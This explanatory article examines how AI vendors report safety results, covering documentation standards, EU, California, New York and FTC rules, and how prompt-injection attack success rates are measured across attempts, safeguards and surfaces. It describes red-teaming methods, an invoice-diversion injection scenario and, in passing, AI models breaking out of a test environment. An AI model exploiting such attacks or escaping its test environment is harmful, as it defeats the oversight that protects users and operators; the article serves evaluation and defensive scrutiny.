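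|---|---|---|
| Version and settings | "Our new model" | Version of 3 March, the same as the one on sale, at default effort |
| Threat | "Malicious instructions in documents" | An outsider who can send invoices, can't see the replies and wants the money sent to another account |
| Test | Not stated | 300 invoices written by a contractor and not used in training; one printed as an example |
| Effort | Not stated | Up to 10 rewrites of each invoice |
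| Safeguards | Not stated | Off; the product on sale asks a person to confirm any new account |
| Grader | Not stated | A language model; staff rechecked 100 random results and found 3 successful attacks that it had missed |
| Result and uncertainty | "More than 90%" blocked | 24 of 300 attacks succeeded (8%; 95% interval 5% to 12%) |
| Baseline | "A major improvement" | 54 of 300 (18%) for the predecessor, with the same method |
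| Regressions | Not stated | Rejected 6% of honest invoices, up from 4% |
| Threshold and reasoning | Not stated | Limit of 10% fixed beforehand; the interval extends above it, so customers can't switch off the confirmation step |
| Known limits | Not stated | Invoices in English only; no attacks by employees |

Both reports are truthful, but only the adequate one lets a reader find a problem with the result. If the grader missed 3 successful attacks in every 100 results, it probably missed about 9 in 300. That would bring the total to 33, or 11%, which is over the vendor's own limit. The new model would still be an improvement over its predecessor, because the same correction would raise the older model's rate to 21%.

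An adequate report makes the product look worse than a thin one does, which may be one reason vendors prefer thin reports. The effort involved is a weaker excuse, since McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their own criteria and found that many needed only a few sentences.

### From "the model scored X" to "the model is safe"

Vendors most often leave out their reasons for thinking a test supports their claim. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what someone claims about a system, what they tested, and what evidence shows that the test supports the claim. Vendors usually answer the first two questions at some length but barely address the third.

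A score can show that a model is safe only if the test measures an ability that would help someone do harm. The testers must also have gotten close to the best performance the model is capable of. The score must fall on the safe side of a threshold that the company can justify, and safeguards must deal with any remaining danger.

Stein-Perlman looked for this reasoning in the dangerous-capability reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published in the first half of 2025, and mostly didn't find it. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, and so had not yet crossed its "high" risk threshold. It reported four biology tests. o3 scored close to the ceiling on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. These results seem to suggest danger, and OpenAI didn't explain why it concluded otherwise.

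The other two companies left similar gaps. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't consistently help people through the hardest stages of making a weapon, but gave only the six multiple-choice results and no score that would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic listed thresholds for many tests of Claude Sonnet 4 without explaining what most of them meant or which tests its decision depended on. It repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but that doesn't prove Sonnet 4 is safe, because Anthropic thought Opus 4 might have dangerous abilities.

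STREAM includes an example of how to supply the missing step. An imaginary company registers in advance that a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert skill. Science undergraduates score 60% on the test, which is multiple-choice and easier than real laboratory work, so a model that does worse is unlikely to be much use to a weapon-maker. If the model scored above 60%, the company would have to test further, because a high score on an easy test doesn't establish that the model is dangerous.

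A company's conclusion can be right even when its argument is bad. Stein-Perlman accepts that Meta's model didn't have dangerous hacking abilities, although the tests Meta relied on had badly underestimated the model. There is also a reasonable case against rigid thresholds, because the science of testing is young and a panel of experts who weigh all the evidence together may judge better than a formula. Reed and colleagues grant this, and ask only that companies publish an indicative set of results that would have worried them, which they could later revise. A company that can't name any result that would have stopped the release has given outsiders little reason to think the tests influenced its decision.

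An 8% attack success rate doesn't show whether an invoice assistant is safe to use, because that also depends on how many malicious invoices arrive, how much money each could divert and whether a person confirms the payment.

### How often documents meet the standard

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Usually two of the three reviewers scored each test independently, then all three settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object. Of the 23 criteria, 8 were met in full by at least one report for at least one test, and another 8 were met only in part. None of the reports met the remaining 7, which included giving an example question, fully explaining how testers brought out the model's abilities, and stating which results would have overturned the conclusion.

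Individual tests did worse than that combined total. The best-documented test in the Opus 4 report at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. The three companies couldn't have been following STREAM, which came out after their reports, and Reed and colleagues think that reporting has become more detailed over time. On the other hand, they chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no model card at all for xAI's Grok 3, and no numerical results on dangerous abilities in Meta's card for Llama 4. (xAI has published cards for later models.)

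Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports, written by developers and outside testers between 2023 and 2025, on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and much lower on the testers' access and resources (0.35) and on how the vendor chose and paid the testers (0.15). A report could get full marks for review if it said it had had none and justified that, so the low scores reflect missing information rather than bad practice. Four Google DeepMind documents scored between 0.56 and 1.44, so a company's reputation for openness is a poor guide to how much any particular document discloses.

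In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers to see whether a reader could check each one using only the information released with it. Using a six-field rubric, Chaudhury found that 21% of the claims (about 13) were directly verifiable. The usual obstacles were ambiguous wording, an incomplete account of the method and lack of access to the test. Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept, and the sample is small. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 33%.

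Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* examined a larger sample of 412 claims. They came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project. On a three-point scale, 38.1% of the claims were well supported and 20.1% were unsubstantiated, with the rest in between. Safety claims scored worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

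These studies don't show that most of the claims are false. A vendor's report that fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded in a private test may be accurate even though nobody outside can verify it. Other claims, such as the length of text that a model accepts, can be easy to verify but useless to a buyer. The two headline figures aren't comparable, because "directly verifiable" is a stricter test than "well supported" and the documents were of different kinds.

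Other rubrics measure whether a document covers a topic. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models search for and grade the public documentation of 50 models. A majority vote decided whether each topic was detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Weighted scores reached about 80% for xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, and most providers scored below 60%. The weights favour safety in general, but jailbreaks, adversarial robustness and red-teaming results together account for only 7 points in 100, so a vendor could leave out all three and still score 93%. The method also doesn't give less credit for a detailed account of a test if the test was bad.

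Documentation much less often includes the information needed to repeat a test. Ghosh and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results in their database lacked at least one basic setting, most often the limit on the length of the model's output. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and test, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none. The database relies on automatic conversion, copied leaderboards and volunteers, so it may have missed settings that a developer mentioned only in the text of a PDF. A missing setting may also have had little effect on the score.

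The lack of second sources is harder to excuse. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-test pairs. Ghosh and colleagues could compare scores from different organisations in 181 cases, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold. Some of those differences will be due to chance, which the threshold doesn't account for, but a buyer with only one source can't see any of them.

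AI companies disclose especially little about how they secure model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed about keeping their 2023 promises. The average was 52% overall but 17% for weight security, where 11 companies scored zero. A company that secures its weights well but doesn't disclose how would also score zero.

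Anyone scoring a document with the checklist can use a rule from *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026), which is to grade the quality of the documentation separately from the confidence it justifies. A clear, well-organised card may rest on evidence that nobody outside the company has seen. Samadi gives little or no credit for items that a document doesn't report, because readers have no sign that the work was done. Redacted items can earn partial credit if the company explains what it removed and why.

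### Corrections and changelogs

Even a complete document will contain mistakes, and readers need to know when a figure has changed. The GPT-6 Astra card opens with a changelog listing changes made on 9, 22 and 29 September 2026. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on the HealthBench medical tests because it had set up the original runs wrongly. It also put a dated note directly above the corrected table, where readers who skip the changelog will still see it.

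The score on HealthBench Professional is now 64.7%. OpenAI doesn't give the old figure in the card, but the launch post gave 63.4%, so the correction probably raised the score by 1.3 points. Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol would then have grown from 2.9 points to 4.2. A mistake of that size is unlikely to change anyone's decision, but readers should be able to see that without having to find an earlier page.

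Other entries concern wording. On 9 September, OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that the absence of observed failures doesn't prove that a model is reliable everywhere. To its credit, OpenAI made its claims more modest after the launch publicity had passed. It also removed a chart that it thought confusing, so readers of the current card can no longer judge the chart for themselves. It handled the change better when it updated some of the alignment tests later that month, putting Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix and a note about them in the main text.

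Forlini compared archived copies of the launch post and found that several scores had changed within hours. Astra's rate on an internal test of hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) went from 4.2% to 2% and back, while the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Astra therefore appeared to hallucinate almost five times less often than Sol on the evening of the launch, and about three times less often by the next day. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card didn't give the number of items in this test, so readers couldn't judge whether such swings were normal.

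OpenAI replied that most tests vary by a few percentage points from run to run, and that it had made the changes to give its best estimate of the performance customers could get. Not all the changes favoured Astra, since two Anthropic models scored higher on HealthBench Professional after them. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised that scores changed so close to a launch, but he wants companies to report what changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

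## What the law requires vendors to publish

Most items on the checklist are voluntary. A vendor that leaves out its margin of error or quietly changes a score usually breaks no law. The European Union and California require developers of the most powerful models to write safety documents, and New York will from 1 January 2027. These laws deal with disasters such as a biological attack, so a vendor can comply without disclosing how often its email assistant follows instructions in a malicious message. Advertising law applies to any factual claim a vendor makes about a product, but it rarely forces the vendor to publish its evidence.

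### Europe: the full report goes to the regulator

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning widely usable models powerful enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). The developer must reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against cyberattack, and test it, including by attacking it.

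The details are in a Code of Practice that the European Commission released on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the Act. The Commission says the Code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused, but a company that hasn't signed must still show by other means that it complies with the Act.

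The main document under the Code is the model report. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out what it must contain, including:

- a description of the model, how the company built it and how people are likely to use it
- the results of every evaluation that bears on systemic risk, with the method, the scoring and a comparison across versions of the model
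- at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each of those evaluations
- the safeguards and their limitations
- any reports by independent outside evaluators, or the reasons for not using one
- the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the conditions under which that argument would fail

A report with all of this would satisfy much of the checklist. It would include examples from the tests, which Reed and colleagues found in none of the three company reports they scored.

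The public doesn't get to read the model report. The law firm BCLP notes in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* that companies give it to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit for these models, before they put a model on the market. The Code asks them to publish only a summary, and only as far as that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A buyer can still ask whether the vendor has submitted a model report and whether its results match those in the public system card.

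These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's power to enforce them only began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Vendors have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025, so a customer still using one of those models may find that no report exists yet.

The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models and order companies to fix problems (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for offences that include giving misleading information in answer to a formal request. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents,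 a Commission spokesman said that it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The AI Office may not be able to read the reports closely. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). After two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment in July, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. A vendor's statement that it has filed a model report is therefore evidence that the document exists, but not that anyone has verified the figures in it.

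### California and New York: a public report at release

California's law requires vendors to publish more. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that this total includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning. Vendors seldom publish their training compute, so a buyer usually can't check whether a model exceeds either threshold.

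A developer must post a transparency report on its website by the day it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report gives only the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use and a way to contact the company.

Under SB 53, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize in their reports their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit such risks and how they keep unreleased model weights from being stolen. The law allows a company to put the report inside a system card or model card, so there may be no separate document with "SB 53" in its title.

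Some information goes only to the state. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB 53* lists filings to the California Office of Emergency Services among a developer's duties, including regular summaries of the risks from models the company uses internally. Companies can also redact the public documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. A buyer who finds an unexplained gap can reasonably ask whether it is a redaction or an omission.

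SB 53 also forbids developers to make "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The ban doesn't apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so the bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably cost the company more.

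The phrase "catastrophic risk" greatly narrows that ban. It means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

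If hidden instructions in invoices tricked a payment assistant into sending a thief $50,000 at a time, it would have to send more than 20,000 payments in one incident before the loss passed SB 53's $1 billion threshold. A vendor that exaggerated how well the assistant resists such invoices would therefore be very unlikely to violate the law, even if its customers lost a lot of money.

New York has a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). According to the law firm Davis Polk, the Act requires developers to file disclosures with the state, publish detailed risk management documents and report safety incidents. The largest developers must also follow the safety frameworks they publish.

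Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment brought the law closer to California's. The law now defines a large developer by the same $500 million in revenue instead of by computing power. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, so the documents New York requires may eventually be more detailed than California's.

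### Is "our most secure model yet" a factual claim?

The American law most relevant to an ordinary security claim is consumer protection law, which is much older than AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it and can act against deceptive claims about any product. The FTC considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer and matters to the customer's decision. A company can deceive people by leaving something out as well as by stating something false.

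Since the 1970s, the FTC has also required advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. A vendor breaks this rule if it announces that its new model resists more attacks than the old one before it has run the comparison, even if the results later support the claim. A company that cites a particular kind of proof, as in "tests show", must have at least that proof. However, the rule doesn't require the company to publish anything. Google may well have had enough unpublished evidence for the Gemini 3 claims that its public documents don't support.

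The rule doesn't apply to puffery, which is praise so vague or exaggerated that no sensible customer would rely on it, such as "the best coffee in the world." Vendors could argue that "our most secure model yet" is puffery, since "secure" has several meanings and the phrase includes no unit of measurement.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because the phrase compares the new model with a short list of older ones, and a tester could run the same attacks on all of them. Buyers also have good reason to rely on the phrase when they choose a model to read their email. Context can turn an opinion into a factual claim, too. In 2000, a federal appeals court ruled in a case brought by Pizza Hut that Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was opinion on its own, but became a claim of fact when the company ran it alongside ads comparing the two chains' sauce and dough. Pizza Hut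 still lost, because it hadn't shown that the claim affected what people bought. Google's phrase appeared with three specific improvements, including "increased resistance to prompt injections", which is a factual claim.

The FTC has treated similar language as factual. In a 2024 case, it alleged that IntelliVision, a facial recognition software company, lacked adequate evidence for its claim to have one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. IntelliVision settled, so no court decided the point.

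Under the FTC's policy, if reasonable customers could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the company is responsible for the false one. "Secure" has several meanings, so a vendor whose model has become better at refusing dangerous questions but worse at resisting hidden instructions would take a risk by calling it the vendor's most secure model without explaining which meaning it intended.

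The FTC is looking at AI companies' safety practices. It sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. Each runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents and safeguards, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC also asked for marketing materials, which would let it compare the companies' statements to customers with their own records. Because a subpoena only demands evidence, a buyer shouldn't count it against either company's claims.

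Even a successful FTC case may do little for a customer who has already been misled. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It normally gets an order forbidding the company to repeat the claim, and can seek penalties if the company disobeys. A buyer who depends on a security claim is better off having the vendor write it into the contract.

### The White House Accord

The newest federal commitments are voluntary. President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) on 29 September 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

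*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four parts of the two-page document. Each company should have controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives all the reports. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from hacking into systems or gaining access in unintended ways.

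*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies later agreed to. By 31 December 2026, each company should have formed its internal team, hired an outside auditor and announced a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

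Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The auditors report to the board committee, and none of the four commitments requires a company to publish their findings. In early 2027, a vendor may be able to say truthfully that it has an outside auditor before that auditor has examined anything. The Accord could still have some indirect legal force, because the FTC's ordinary rules on deception could apply to a company that falsely advertised that it had kept these promises.

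### Where everyday prompt injection falls

The European rules also concentrate on severe harm. The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Managing these risks includes some ordinary security work. For example, safeguards that stop a model from helping with weapons must withstand jailbreaks, and companies must protect model weights from theft. A test of whether an email assistant leaks a passport number, like the one Google published for Gemini 2.5, would be relevant only if the weakness it tests for could lead to one of the four risks.

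The AI Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, those used for sensitive purposes such as screening job applicants, come closer to what a buyer wants. Providers of these systems will have to tell customers what level of robustness and cybersecurity they tested for and what level to expect. The EU has postponed the rules until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Most email and coding assistants won't count as high-risk.

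Vendors can currently choose whether to publish their attack success rates for prompt injections. A buyer who can't find a vendor's rate should ask for it, since a vendor that has advertised an improvement in the United States should already have evidence for that claim.

| Instrument | What it covers | Who sees the document | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (enforceable since 2 August 2026) | Systemic risks from the most powerful models | The AI Office sees the full model report; the public may see a summary | The AI Office, which can evaluate models itself |
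| California's SB 53 (in force since 1 January 2026) | Catastrophic risks from frontier models | The public sees the transparency report and framework; the state receives further filings | The attorney general, who can sue; no routine check of the figures |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Severe risks from frontier models | The public sees the risk management documents; the state receives disclosures and incident reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general can seek penalties |
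| FTC rules on deceptive claims (long in force) | Any factual claim that matters to customers, including everyday security | Nobody outside the company, unless the FTC demands the evidence | The FTC, if it investigates |
| White House Accord (voluntary; first deadlines 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027) | Internal controls on frontier models | The board committee sees the auditors' reports | An outside auditor that the company hires |

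## Reading attack success rates

Vendors that publish an attack success rate can choose how to calculate it, and their choices can change the figure greatly. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

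### How testers produce the figure

Testers first write scenarios. Each has a task (e.g. summarising an inbox), an environment (e.g. a simulated mailbox) and an attacker's goal (e.g. getting the assistant to forward a bank statement). The testers then write or collect attacks and run the model on each scenario, usually many times, because a model may follow a hidden instruction on one run and ignore it on the next. After each run, a grader decides whether the attack succeeded. The grader can be a person, another language model or a program that checks whether the bank statement left the mailbox. Finally, the testers average the verdicts to get the attack success rate.

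They can average in two ways. The attempt-level rate is the share of all attempts that succeed. The scenario-level rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds within the attempt budget, k, which is the number of tries the attacker gets per scenario. In this invented example, testers attack two email assistants ten times in each of five scenarios:

| Scenario | Successful attacks on assistant A | Successful attacks on assistant B |
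|---|---|---|
| Summarise the inbox | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Reply to a supplier | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Book a meeting | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| File an expense claim | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Find an attachment | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| **Attempt-level rate** | 7 of 50 (14%) | 7 of 50 (14%) |
| **Scenario-level rate, k = 10** | 2 of 5 (40%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |

A and B are equally vulnerable to a criminal who sends one malicious email to each of thousands of companies, but B is much more vulnerable to a criminal who can keep attacking one particular company. A's weakness is also easier to fix, since the company could stop using A for inbox summaries.

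Some testers divide by something else. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a month-long public competition in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models. Of about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 succeeded, or about 3.4%. But the paper's main measure divides successes by user sessions, which gives an average of 12.7%. A vendor could truthfully quote either figure, or a rate of 100% by type of bad behaviour, because every model failed repeatedly on every type that the organisers had set as a target.

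Testers also have to decide whether to count attacks that the model never sees. Suppose they plant 100 malicious web pages. One agent opens 80 of them and obeys 8, while a clumsier agent gets lost, opens only 40 and obeys 6. The clumsier agent looks safer if testers count all the planted pages (6% against 8%), but less safe if they count only the pages each agent opened (15% against 10%). In its browser tests of Opus 4.5, Anthropic counted only the attacks that each model encountered, which is fairer to a model that navigates well.

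The grader's mistakes matter most when few attacks succeed. If 10 of 1,000 attacks succeed and the grader wrongly counts 2% of the failures as successes, it adds about 20 false successes, and the reported rate is about 3% instead of 1%. Anthropic graded those browser tests with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that it sometimes reported successes that hadn't happened but missed almost no real ones, so the published rates were probably a little too high. For its later browser tests, Anthropic switched to a program that checks what happened in the simulated environment.

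*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate, much like a survival rate in a medical trial. Doctors want to know how the treatment would work for patients similar to those in the trial, and a buyer wants to know how a model would stand up to attacks similar to those tested. The estimate is therefore useful only if the testers define what counts as success, which goals the attackers have and what resources they can use. Even a perfectly measured rate would have nothing to do with safety if the testers defined a harmful answer as, for example, one containing the word "hibiscus".

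It is a mistake to compare one model's attack success rate after a single attempt with another's after ten. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that nobody would compare three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one, yet they found that similar mismatches are common in published work on jailbreaks.

### From one attempt to many

If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance that it fails is 1 − p. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

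1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack that works 2% of the time has about an 87% chance of working at least once in 100 tries. This assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that the result of one doesn't affect the others.

The Opus 4.5 results don't fit the assumption that every attempt has the same, independent chance of success. At 4.7% per attempt, an attacker would succeed about 38% of the time with ten attempts and about 99% with a hundred. The reported figures are 33.6% and 63%.

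The likely reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. The attacker soon gets through in an easy scenario, but attempts in a hard one tend to all fail, because whatever stopped the first will probably stop the fiftieth. The last column of the table shows an invented example in which each attempt has an 8% chance of success in 60% of the scenarios and no chance in the other 40%.

| Attempts | Reported for Opus 4.5 | Every attempt has a 4.7% chance | Invented mixture |
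|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 33.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% | 60.0% |

This crude mixture comes close to all three reported figures, but other mixtures would fit about as well, so the figures don't prove that 40% of the scenarios are safe. A small chance of success in those scenarios would also explain why the reported rate ended slightly above 60%.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes the same pattern more formally. It shows that, on any single problem, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially with the number of tries. Averaged over many problems, that chance usually shrinks much more slowly, because a few very hard problems account for most of the remaining failures. The paper finds such hard cases both in mathematics problems and in attempts to jailbreak leading models with 159 harmful requests.

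*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each harmful request its own chance of success, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1). This is more realistic than using a single value of p for every request, but the predictions can still be wrong. A beta distribution fitted to the Opus 4.5 figures for one and ten attempts predicts a success rate of about 85% after a hundred, but the reported rate is 63%. If a vendor publishes only the rate for one attempt, a buyer can't reliably work out the rate for a hundred and should ask for it.

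The simple formula can at least give an upper limit. When scenarios differ in difficulty and the attacker keeps repeating the same kind of attempt, the true rate is always below the formula's result for the average p. This limit doesn't hold for an attacker who learns from failures, since later attempts may be much better than the first.

A model's settings can also change how much repeating an attack helps. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts at different "temperatures", a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The average success rate for one try stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual prompts became much more varied. With no randomness, a model gives the same answer every time, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a failed prompt. With more randomness, the same average may come from many prompts that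 each work occasionally, so a prompt that fails once may work on a later try.

An improvement can look much larger by one rate than by the other. Anthropic's coding tests give the attacker 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Anthropic reports that 7.03% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.56%, less than a twelfth as many, against the newer Claude Opus 5. But the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded fell only from 23 to 13. This smaller improvement is more relevant to a company that expects patient attackers.

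### How conditions change the figure

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, published in May 2026, gives prompt injection results for several surfaces, with and without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds to its products. The figures below are for the model with "thinking" on, a setting in which it reasons at length before it acts.

| Surface | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, safeguards off | Successful attempts, safeguards on | Scenarios broken, safeguards off | Scenarios broken, safeguards on |
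|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 81 of 129 | 5 of 129 |

In the browser, the safeguards stopped all but about one in sixty of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. They stopped about 70% of such attacks in coding and less than 30% in computer use, where the model operates a desktop by looking at the screen and clicking. A buyer therefore can't assume that safeguards will help as much on one surface as on another. Readers can't interpret a figure such as "31.5%" or "0.5%" for Opus 4.8 without knowing which surface was tested and which safeguards were in place.

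In the computer use row, the safeguards reduced the share of successful attempts but increased the number of broken scenarios. Anthropic explains that in one scenario, the attacker succeeded in none of 200 attempts without safeguards and one of 200 with them. That single success was enough to count the scenario as broken, so the scenario-level rate rose. With only 14 scenarios, each one changes the rate by about 7 percentage points, and a result of 7 in 14 is compatible with a true rate from 23% to 77%. Anthropic rightly says the change wasn't statistically significant.

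The success rates for browsing and coding also aren't directly comparable, because the attacks came from different sources. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, produced the attacks on coding and computer use, while professional red teamers wrote the browser attacks. The browsing rate was more than four times the coding rate, but with different attackers the coding rate might have been higher.

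Without safeguards, turning off thinking raised the attempt-level attack success rate in coding from 7.03% to 17.44% but lowered it in the browser from 31.5% to 17.8%. Anthropic doesn't explain why the effects were opposite. A company that plans to turn thinking off to save money should look up the results for that setting.

"With safeguards" is a vague condition because results depend on which safeguards the vendor used. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 as a browser agent in 2025, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone, according to its article on prompt injection defences. The safeguards then in use reduced that only to 7.6%, but an improved set reduced it to 1.4%. Anthropic also tested Opus 4.8 twice with safeguards on the same 129 browser scenarios. Attackers succeeded in 5 scenarios in the test for the model's own system card, and in 1 in the test for the Opus 5 card, where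 Anthropic used stronger safeguards.

Stricter safeguards can make a product less useful. A filter that rejected every email would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would also block all legitimate email. With safeguards on, Opus 4.8 did slightly worse than Opus 4.7 against the coding attacks, but Anthropic considered it a better compromise because it mistook legitimate content for an attack less often. A buyer should therefore ask how often the safeguards block legitimate work as well as how often they miss an attack.

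Success rates also depend on the type of attack. In the 2025 competition, indirect prompt injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions on average, and direct attacks by the user in 5.7%. But when Gray Swan later tested Opus 4.5 and other models with a selection of attacks from its competitions, adding jailbreaks and other direct attacks raised the success rates. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5 has one chart for indirect attacks alone and another for all the attacks combined, and The Decoder doesn't specify which chart the 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% come from. A company worried only about malicious web pages and emails would need to know which it was, because the rates in the combined chart are higher.

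Attacks can also succeed more often in longer conversations. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that the security company Promptfoo jailbroke OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in 4.3% of cases in a baseline test and 78.5% when the attack could continue over several messages. A vendor that tested only single messages would have missed most of these jailbreaks.

### Static tests and adaptive attacks

Google DeepMind's warning about relying on static tests applies to Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. Gray Swan built it from 4,700 attacks that had worked in the 2025 competition and that a strict automatic grader had approved, then replayed them against 19 models. The attacks made models break their rules on between 20% and 60% of the target behaviours with a single attempt, and on close to 100% for most models with ten attempts.

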